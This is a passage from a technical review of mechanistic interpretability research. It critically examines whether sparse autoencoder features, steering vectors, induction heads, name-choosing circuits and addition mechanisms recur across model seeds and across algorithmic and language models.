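where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F^2 = \lVert A_N \rVert_F^2 + \lVert A_0 \rVert_F^2 - 2\operatorname{tr}(O^\top A_N^\top A_0).$$

Only the last term depends on $O$, so the best rotation maximizes that trace. If $A_N^\top A_0 = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the best rotation is $R = UV^\top$. The constraint $O^\top O = I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so $O$ preserves all lengths and angles within the second seed's activations.

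The table shows the explained variance of one seed's SAE on another seed's activations, before and after rotation.

| Models | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket, shared input and output matrices | negative at every internal point | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Bracket, nothing shared | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The results for the bracket model and Pythia-70m agree closely. In both, an SAE trained on one seed usually fails on another, but a single fitted rotation makes it reconstruct well again. Neither result seems to depend on an exact task or on natural text.

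But successful reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. McCann also gave the bracket model's SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. This noise varies as much in each direction as the activations do but contains no information about brackets. The SAE still reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann uses this baseline to show how badly the SAE does on another seed without rotation. The baseline also implies that lining up the directions with the most variance would be enough to produce most of the score after rotation. McCann reports it only for the bracket model, so we don't know how much of Pythia's recovery it would explain.

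### How random is the rotation?

McCann argues that the rotation between two seeds is a uniformly random one. Part of the evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place. In $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(R).$$

A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 32.00 for Pythia-70m. The measured average was 31.99. In the bracket models with nothing shared, the distance was 10.80 to 11.25, compared with a predicted 11.31. McCann also found no detectable difference between the eigenvalues of the Pythia rotations, which encode the rotation angles, and those of random rotations.

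These results fit a random rotation, but some non-random rotations would pass the same tests. Shifting every coordinate along one place, with the last moving to the front, also gives a trace of zero and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann ruled out this shift by showing that $R$ is not close to any reordering of the coordinates, but the same shift in a different basis would pass every check. Still, we would expect a random relationship because the two seeds start from independent random weights.

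Checkpoints from a single run stay partly aligned. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, the distance at layer 3 was 16.81. The average cosine between each coordinate direction and its rotated version, which is the trace divided by $d$, was 0.72, compared with almost exactly zero between seeds. An SAE from the later checkpoint scored 0.907 on that checkpoint's activations. On the earlier checkpoint's activations, it scored −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after. These results come from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann considers them the most doubtful part of the study.

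### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared their decoder directions, a common way to test whether two models learned the same features. In the bracket models with shared matrices, the average cosine between a direction and its best match in the other SAE was 0.89 at the later points in the model. In Pythia-70m, it was 0.91 to 0.93 at the intermediate layers.

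These numbers are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If one seed's features point in directions unrelated to the other's, so should the decoder directions that represent them. Each Pythia SAE had 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{512}$, so the best of 4,096 should on average be no higher than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 4096}{512}} \approx 0.18.$$

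The same formula gives about 0.44 for the bracket model, with 512 latents in 64 dimensions. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated directions. But the decoder has to write in the same coordinates the encoder reads from, so a rotation should affect both.

A likelier explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder directions barely moved during training. The directions would then match regardless of what the models had learned. If two copies of a direction drift independently from the same starting point and each ends up with a cosine of $c$ to it, the cosine between them is about $c^2$. A match of 0.92 therefore requires $c \approx 0.96$.

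This is plausible, since McCann used only 65,536 tokens of text to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, and their decoder directions still stayed near their random starting values. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they compared normal SAEs with restricted ones, including some whose directions could not move far from their starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing latents changes the intended behaviour. An SAE can therefore do well on standard tests with directions that are mostly random.

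SAEs with different starting weights can learn different features even when trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical activations in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained on different, randomly rotated models would probably not share more.

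The comparison isn't exact, because Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, while McCann's use a sparsity penalty. SAEs with a sparsity penalty agree with each other more often, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of their latents matched. But the SAEs in those studies were trained on the same model, so there was no rotation between them.

The problem has a precedent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably explains an earlier report of matching features in neighbouring layers.

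McCann doesn't state which starting weights the SAEs used, so shared initialisation remains an inference. Retraining one SAE from different starting weights would be an easy test. If the match fell to about 0.18, the original agreement came from the initialisation. A fairer test for shared features would use independently initialised SAEs and rotate one set of decoder directions into the other seed's coordinates before matching them.

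### Do the same latents fire?

Two latents can share a direction without doing the same job. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure how much two latents $j$ and $k$ fire together by

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

They proved that this can be 0 when the decoder directions are identical and 1 when they are perpendicular, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, one SAE might have a single latent for "bank", while another splits it into "river bank" and "money bank" latents that have the same decoder direction but never fire together.

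McCann compared firing patterns using a related measure, ordinary correlation. McCann ran one seed's SAE on both seeds' activations for the same text, then correlated how strongly each latent fired on the two. The table gives the range of average correlations across points in the model.

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket, shared matrices | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
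| Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Rotation helps, but the Pythia correlations remain modest. A correlation of 0.44 means a latent's firing on one seed accounts for about 19% of the variance in its firing on the other. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.5.

Explained variance could still reach 0.99 because it measures how well the SAE reconstructs the rotated activation it receives, not whether that activation resembles the first seed's activation on the same token. Comparing firing patterns does test this resemblance, and in Pythia-70m the patterns agree only partially. McCann's conclusion that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds fits the reconstruction scores but is too strong for the firing patterns.

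Even a high correlation would not prove that the two models learned the same features. The test uses a single SAE, so it doesn't compare features learned separately from each model. If rotation brings the two seeds' activations close together, any direction, even a meaningless one, will give similar readings on both. Running the test with random decoder and encoder directions would show how much of the 0.25 to 0.44 correlation comes from this similarity.

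Matching latents one by one may also be too strict. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs trained from different seeds and found that the latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents had little effect individually, but the low-dimensional spaces they spanned together did reappear, and each SAE divided those spaces up differently. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found something similar for graphs of how latents affect one another. Matching latents one to one reconstructed 0.22 of another seed's graph, and matching each latent to a combination of several others raised this to 0.57. Two Pythia seeds might therefore share more than a comparison of individual latents can detect.

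A more direct test is to check whether matched latents have the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass such a test and how many have similar directions.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built each one from two contrasting sets of inputs:

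$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{first set}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{second set}], \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $\alpha$ sets the dose. McCann built the vectors on one seed and added them unchanged to others. In the bracket models with shared matrices, this gave three different results:

- A vector that shifts the reported depth worked almost equally well on the other seeds, with an effect 1.02 times as large at a dose of 2.
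- A vector that stops the model from reporting a string as invalid needed about four times the dose on the other seeds.
- A vector that strengthens the signal for closing brackets had no effect on its own seed at a dose of 0.5 but lowered accuracy by 18.3 percentage points on the others. At a dose of 1, its effect on the others was 8.43 times as large.

McCann calls the last pattern "inverted" and reports that all three vectors tested in Pythia-70m followed it. One vector was for positive versus negative sentiment, one for which of two names to predict, and one for large versus small numbers. Each was built from 20 sentences per class. The vectors changed the output of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as the output of the model they came from.

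In both the Pythia experiment and the bracket example, "inverted" means only that a vector's effect was larger across seeds than within one. The name is misleading because it suggests that a vector for positive sentiment makes another seed more negative, and in a post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann does describe the vectors as steering the opposite way. But the Pythia experiment used KL divergence, which measures how much the output changed and not in which direction. The bracket example doesn't show a reversal either, because the vector had no effect on its own seed.

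A random rotation would make the sentiment direction almost perpendicular to the original, so the unrotated vector should be unrelated to sentiment in the other seed, and there is no reason to expect a reversal. The large changes may be damage that any vector of that length would cause. Adding random vectors of the same length to the other seeds would test this.

The difference between three patterns and one also can't be attributed to training on brackets rather than language. McCann attributes it to the shared matrices, which keep some directions, such as the one for depth, the same in every bracket model that has them. The Pythia seeds have no shared matrices. This explanation is reasonable, and steering the bracket models that share nothing could test it, but the steering results come only from the bracket models with shared matrices. If all three bracket vectors also failed in the models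 that share nothing, the bracket and Pythia results would agree.

McCann advises rotating a steering vector before using it on another seed. This follows from the rotation account, but the post lists it as a prediction, and the study has no results for rotated vectors.

### The random-transformer baseline

SAEs can produce latents that look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some random versions used the weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embedding and unembedding matrices.

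They used Llama 3.1 70B to score 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, they gave the model examples of text on which the latent fired and had it write an explanation. They then gave it new examples with certain tokens marked, and it had to use only the explanation to classify whether those were the tokens on which the latent fired.

In many settings, SAEs on random models scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones, and their reconstruction scores were often similar. The random models scored relatively low at small sizes such as Pythia-70m, but the gap narrowed in larger models. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the method could detect latents with no consistent meaning.

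The latents of random models were usually simple. One fired on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". A random network can produce latents like these because it preserves much of the structure of its input. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is the same sparse combination of new directions. An SAE can recover it without the network having computed anything useful. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which of these effects matters more.

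A different measure did separate the models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activity in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four different words has an entropy of 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where some latents fired on many different words and still had accurate explanations. In random models it stayed low.

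Anyone claiming that an SAE has found learned features should therefore run the same analysis on a model with random weights. Only results beyond that baseline are evidence of learning. For McCann's study, this would mean training an SAE on one untrained Pythia-70m seed, fitting a rotation to another untrained seed, and measuring reconstruction and firing patterns as before. If the untrained pair did as well as the trained pair, the rotation result would not be evidence of learned features.

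SAEs may beat the random-network baseline more easily on algorithmic tasks. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that in language, a single rare word often carries a concept, so a random network that preserves words also appears to preserve concepts. A knight fork in chess, however, depends on where several pieces stand, so it can't be identified from any single move in the input.

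Bracket depth is like the knight fork in this respect, because the same bracket can appear at any depth. Even an untrained bracket model would probably yield a tidy latent for each type of bracket, so it would be better to compare how accurately the latents of trained and untrained models track depth and validity, which the researcher can calculate exactly for every string.

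## Copying, addition and agreement in both kinds of model

The bracket model and Pythia-70m do different tasks, so running one method on both cannot show that they share a mechanism. A fairer comparison needs tasks studied in both kinds of model, such as copying a repeated sequence, choosing between two names and adding numbers. Researchers have explained in detail how a small transformer does each of these tasks, and have looked for the same mechanisms in language models.

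### Copying with two heads

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the text has the form [A][B]...[A], and a good guess for the next token is [B], "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads make this prediction in two-layer models without MLPs:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before.
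2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Mrs" looks for a position that records "Mrs" as its previous token. It finds "Dursley" and attends there.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises its logit.

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the position of "Dursley" doesn't yet hold any information about the token before it.

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, which gives researchers a simple test. They repeat a random sequence of $s$ tokens and measure how much attention a head pays, from each repeated token, to the token that followed it the first time:

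$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1},$$

where $A_{m,n}$ is the attention from position $m$ to position $n$. A perfect induction head scores 1.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. They also measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions, as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 over the same period. One-layer models showed neither induction heads nor this rise in the loss difference.

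To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture. A head decides where to attend by matching against a vector at each position, called a key. They replaced each key $k_j$ with a mixture of itself and the previous one,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns the proportion $\sigma(\alpha)$. This does the previous-token head's job without needing an extra layer. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

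The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning gets weaker as models grow. In small attention-only models, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues consider their ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They did not ablate their largest models, relying instead on the timing and on examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head continued repeated text, another matched words across English, French and German, and a third put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one.

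Olsson and colleagues also changed their definition of an induction head for large models. Tracing the wiring through a large model's weights was too hard, so they defined the head by what it does on repeated random tokens. Their large-model results therefore show that the behaviour recurs, but they don't establish whether a previous-token head feeds each induction head, as in the two-layer models. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, reproduced the induction-head finding in Pythia models.

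### Learning from examples without copying

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Later studies tested this on prompts such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where the model can't copy the answer, "Cairo", because it does not appear in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "give the capital". To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

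Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of one type intact when they ablated the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did much more. But on the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with size. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using one name for two abilities.

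In Pythia-70m, the smallest of the 12 models, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on learning from examples. The model's induction scores were similar to those of larger models, but its function-vector scores were very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. The top 2% of its 48 heads is also only one head. A researcher who studied only this model could have overestimated the role of induction heads in larger ones.

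Across the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, close to the start of the period that Olsson and colleagues identified. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Some of these began as induction heads, which raised the possibility that models need to learn copying first.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by weakening the incentive to copy. They trained a billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings but ignored its errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%.

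The model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, it outperformed the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. This kind of learning therefore doesn't require strong copying, but it might still require weak copying, because the model did develop some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones.

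Induction heads can even make a model less accurate. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) examined prompts that show some combinations of parts and ask for a new one. It replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads in two Pythia models with those heads' outputs on other prompts. When the model already had the preceding tokens right, its accuracy on the next part of the answer rose from 2% to 36% in a partly trained Pythia-1.4B and from 18% to 49% in Pythia-2.8B. Accuracy on complete answers rose much less, from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%, so copying was only one of the obstacles.

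Other tasks depend heavily on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing all of them from models that had to learn the structure of artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above it. Copying by induction clearly occurs in both small and large models, but the claim that it explains most in-context learning holds only for some tasks and some measures.

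### Choosing a name with two heads or twenty-six

The John-and-Mary task allows a closer comparison of circuits. In GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified 26 heads that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They divide the work as follows:

- Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and signal that the name has appeared before. Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, send the same signal.
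- S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") use that signal to steer the next group's attention away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The 26 heads also include copy-suppression heads and backup name movers. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. If these heads attended fully to a given name, their calculated output would place that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

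In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced the task to symbols. The model receives two names and then one of them again, such as "John Mary Mary", and must output the name that appears only once. The vocabulary has six names and two markers, and the residual stream is eight dimensions wide.

With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads, it solved the task perfectly. One head attends to the first two positions and adds both names to the output. The other writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one. If $c$ and $i$ are the directions for the correct and incorrect names, then

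$$(c + i) + (c - i) = 2c,$$

so the incorrect name cancels out. The real heads only approximate this division of labour.

| Job | GPT-2 small | One layer, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | duplicate-token and induction heads | no separate head |
| Exclude it | S-inhibition heads redirect attention | the contrastive head lowers its logit |
| Copy to the output | name movers, mainly the correct name | the additive head, both names |
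| Lower the correct name | copy-suppression heads | none |
| Replace missing heads | backup name movers | none |

GPT-2 small and the two-head model both copy names and exclude the repeated one, but in a different order. GPT-2 small excludes the repeated name before copying, by changing where the name movers attend. The two-head model copies both names and subtracts the repeated one.

Adhikari's second model, which has two layers with one head each, is closer to GPT-2 small. Blocking the first layer's effect on the second layer's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small also influence the name movers through their queries. Blocking the first layer's effect on the values cut accuracy by 93%, while blocking its effect on the keys cut it by only 27%. These ablations suggest that the first layer acts mainly through queries and values, although the paper's abstract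 attributes the model's success mainly to queries and keys.

The symbolic task is also easier in ways unrelated to language. The names are always in the same positions, so adding the first two and subtracting the third would be enough to solve it. Without position information, the two-head model's accuracy fell to about 70%. Every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs, so the model's perfect score isn't evidence that it would generalise.

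Language models have to handle varied wording, and their circuits can change with it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared two sentence templates in a Pythia model. The same head detected the repeated name in both templates, but in one it also detected the repeated word "to", which helped the model identify the recipient.

The contrast between two heads and 26 depends partly on what researchers count. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that reached a given score on its own test of the task. GPT-2 small needed three heads to reach 0.9, and no pair scored above 0.466. It needed four to reach 0.95, while five retrained versions needed two or three. Wang and colleagues' list is much longer because it includes heads that supply information to other heads, oppose them or replace them.

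### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues' modular addition model represents each number as an angle. For a frequency $k$, the angle of the number $a$ is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and subtracting 113 from the sum leaves the angle in the same position because it removes only full turns.

Take 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113, and the frequency $k = 14$, one of the five the model uses.

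1. The embedding turns the numbers into the cosines and sines of their angles. The angle for 100 is 140.2°, so it becomes (−0.77, 0.64). The angle for 50 is 70.1°, so it becomes (0.34, 0.94).
2. The attention heads and MLP combine these values using the standard rules for adding angles. If $\theta$ is the angle for 100 and $\varphi$ the angle for 50, then

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$
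$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

This gives (−0.86, −0.50), an angle of 210.3°.

3. The output matrices give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The angle for 37 is also 210.3°, so it scores 1.

One frequency isn't enough to single out 37, because 45 has almost the same angle and scores 0.998. Adding the other frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52) separates them. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

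The weights closely match this explanation. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits can be built from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with that sum even reduced the test loss, from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

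The embedding also contains a sixth frequency, which later parts of the model barely use. So even in this model, finding a periodic representation of numbers doesn't prove that the model uses it to add.

### Number features in language models

Ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, requires a model to represent how large the answer is. A circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit of 36 + 59, but 95 and 85 fall at the same point on it.

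Language models contain periodic features that represent numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that MLPs mainly used slowly varying waves to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly used rapidly varying ones for properties such as whether it was odd or even. Models trained on addition from scratch used only the slow waves and were less accurate. Giving them embeddings from a pretrained language model restored their performance.

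In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models rotate the helices for $a$ and $b$ to produce the helix for $a+b$. The proposed method is much like the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues.

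Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, do arithmetic with what they call a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range or an answer having a certain remainder, and raise the logits of matching answers. Together these neurons usually produce the correct sum, though none determines it alone.

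Because the two accounts cover two of the same models, a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires whenever the answer ends in 5 is a heuristic, but its activity is also periodic, so a researcher could fit it with waves. Good fits to waves therefore don't by themselves show that a model adds by rotation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found parallel paths for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given 36 + 59, one path estimates the approximate size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. The researchers describe the last-digit step as a lookup table, not a rotation.

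The representation therefore recurs more clearly than the algorithm. Both kinds of model have periodic number features, and both combine several pieces of partial information to identify one answer. The evidence that language models combine them by rotation is mixed. The way numbers are split in the input may also matter, because Quirke and Barez's addition model, which reads one digit at a time, adds column by column with carries instead.

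### The same extraction method on four tasks

Such comparisons are difficult when each model has to be explained by hand. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) proposes an automatic method for finding the few directions in a layer that a task depends on. The paper applies it to small transformers trained on a Markov chain or on modular addition, and to six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B.

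A direction matters to a task only if the activations vary along it and the output responds to that variation. Let $H$ hold the activations on $N$ inputs, one per row, after subtracting their average. Let $J$ hold the gradients of the task's outputs with respect to those activations. The method calculates the singular value decomposition

$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

and keeps the first $r$ columns of $U$, which correspond to the largest singular values. The core is the space

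$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{span}(H^\top U_r).$$

A direction contributes to the product only if activations vary along it and the output is sensitive to it.

If $P$ projects onto the core, replacing an activation $h$ with $Ph$ keeps only the core, and replacing it with $h - Ph$ removes the core. Schiffman calls a core sufficient if the model still works with only the core, and necessary if removing the core reduces performance to about chance.

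#### A Markov chain

The simplest task has four tokens. At each step, the current token repeats with probability 0.75 or changes to the next one in a fixed cycle with probability 0.25, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Schiffman trained three one-layer models of width 64 and found a three-dimensional core in each. Accuracy was 74.8% with only the core kept and between 24% and 26% with the core removed.

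The cores of models trained from different seeds pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their overlap was about 0.03, and random directions would give 3/64, or 0.047. This agrees with McCann's finding that independently trained models store information in unrelated coordinates. But the models had learned the same dynamics. A linear rule fitted to how each core changes from one token to the next had nearly the same eigenvalues as the Markov chain: $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and about 0.5.

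The small size of the core is less surprising than the dynamics, because a linear readout with only four possible outputs would limit the core to four dimensions. Ordinary principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, also found almost exactly the same core.

#### Modular addition

The next models added numbers modulo 53. They showed grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a model has learned its training examples. When this rise occurred, around epoch 800, compact cores formed in which adding 1 to the answer corresponded to a rotation. The models trained from the three seeds used different frequencies, so they shared the general algorithm but not its details.

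The cores then grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as training continued to epoch 20,000. They grew only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When Schiffman turned it off soon after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

A penalty on squared weights can make a solution larger because the penalty is lowest when the model spreads its strength over every useful frequency. Suppose two frequencies are equally useful, and the model needs a total strength of 1. Using one frequency gives a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, while using both at half strength gives $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. With a modulus of 53 there are 26 frequencies, each needing a cosine and a sine, for a total of 52 dimensions.

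The extra dimensions are mostly redundant. At epoch 2,000, ten dimensions were enough to preserve accuracy, but 18 had to be removed to destroy it.

Nanda and colleagues' model used only five of its 56 available frequencies, even though they trained it for 40,000 epochs with the same weight decay setting. So weight decay doesn't always spread the computation across so many frequencies. One possible reason for the difference is that all of Schiffman's models, with or without weight decay, had dropout, which may also encourage redundancy. The two experiments also differ in modulus, depth and batch size.

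#### Subject–verb agreement

For the language models, Schiffman used prompts such as "The key to the cabinets" and measured the preference for a plural verb:

$$f = (\ell_{\text{are}} + \ell_{\text{were}}) - (\ell_{\text{is}} + \ell_{\text{was}}),$$

where each $\ell$ is a logit. Performance is the probability that a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher score than one with a singular subject, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

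In all six models, a single direction in a late layer controlled agreement. Keeping only that direction gave scores of 0.92 to 0.997, higher than the intact models' 0.81 to 0.93. Removing it lowered scores to between 0.10 and 0.24, and reversing it lowered them to 0.09 or less. With the direction reversed, GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal".

The scores after removal are below chance, so the models chose the wrong verb more often than they would have by guessing. This is probably because the other noun in these prompts always had the opposite number. Without information about "key", the model may make the verb agree with "cabinets".

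This direction is close to an ordinary steering vector. If $y$ labels each prompt as singular or plural and a linear readout $w$ is fitted by least squares, so that $w = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top y$, the one-dimensional core is proportional to

$$H^\top H w = H^\top y \propto \mu_{\text{plural}} - \mu_{\text{singular}},$$

the difference between the average activations on plural and singular prompts. In practice, the core direction and this difference had an average cosine of 0.92.

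### Does a two-way choice force a one-dimensional answer?

Choosing between a singular and a plural verb gives a single score, but the core can have more than one dimension if that score is a nonlinear function of the activations. If the score is linear, $f(h) = w^\top h + b$, the gradient is $w$ on every prompt, and the core can have only one dimension.

In earlier layers, the rest of the network makes the function nonlinear, so each prompt can have its own gradient and the core can have many dimensions even though the score is a single number. For GPT-2 Large, Schiffman extracted the core after the last layer and its final rescaling, where the function is linear, so a one-dimensional core was guaranteed. In the other five models it was not guaranteed, but the second direction was still only 1/531 to 1/40 as strong as the first. One layer earlier in GPT-2 Large, the ratio was about 1/2,500.

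A two-way choice therefore doesn't guarantee a one-dimensional core, although most of the agreement cores come from layers near the output, where little computation remains to make the function nonlinear.

The name-choosing task appears to confirm this. It also has a single score, the difference between two names' logits, but its cores are much larger.

| Task | Width of the model | Dimensions in the core |
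|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 64 | 3 |
| Modular addition | 128 | about 15, growing to 50 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 768 to 5,120 | 1 |
| Name-choosing | 768 to 5,120 | 16 to 143 |

The name-choosing comparison is not entirely fair, because the agreement task always involves comparing the same four verbs, while each name-choosing prompt can involve a different pair of names. Even a linear readout would therefore have many different gradients in the name-choosing task. Using the same pair of names in every prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the task's extra steps.

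Those extra steps matter. A core taken only at the last token, with 7 to 21 dimensions, was enough to choose the name, but removing it hardly affected most models. Schiffman also had to remove a second core at the repeated name. On new prompts, removing both reduced the scores to between 0.53 and 0.69, so in some models the cores still left out part of the computation.

A linear rule describing how the repeated-name core affects the final core also transferred between models. When Schiffman swapped the repeated-name core between prompts, a model's own rule explained an average of 77% of the change in its final core, and a rule from another model explained 60% after the coordinates were aligned. This is good evidence that these language models, which did not include Pythia, share a mechanism. The study included no algorithmic model trained on agreement or name-choosing, so it can't show that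 those mechanisms recur across the two kinds of model.

### Testing whether two models share an interpretation

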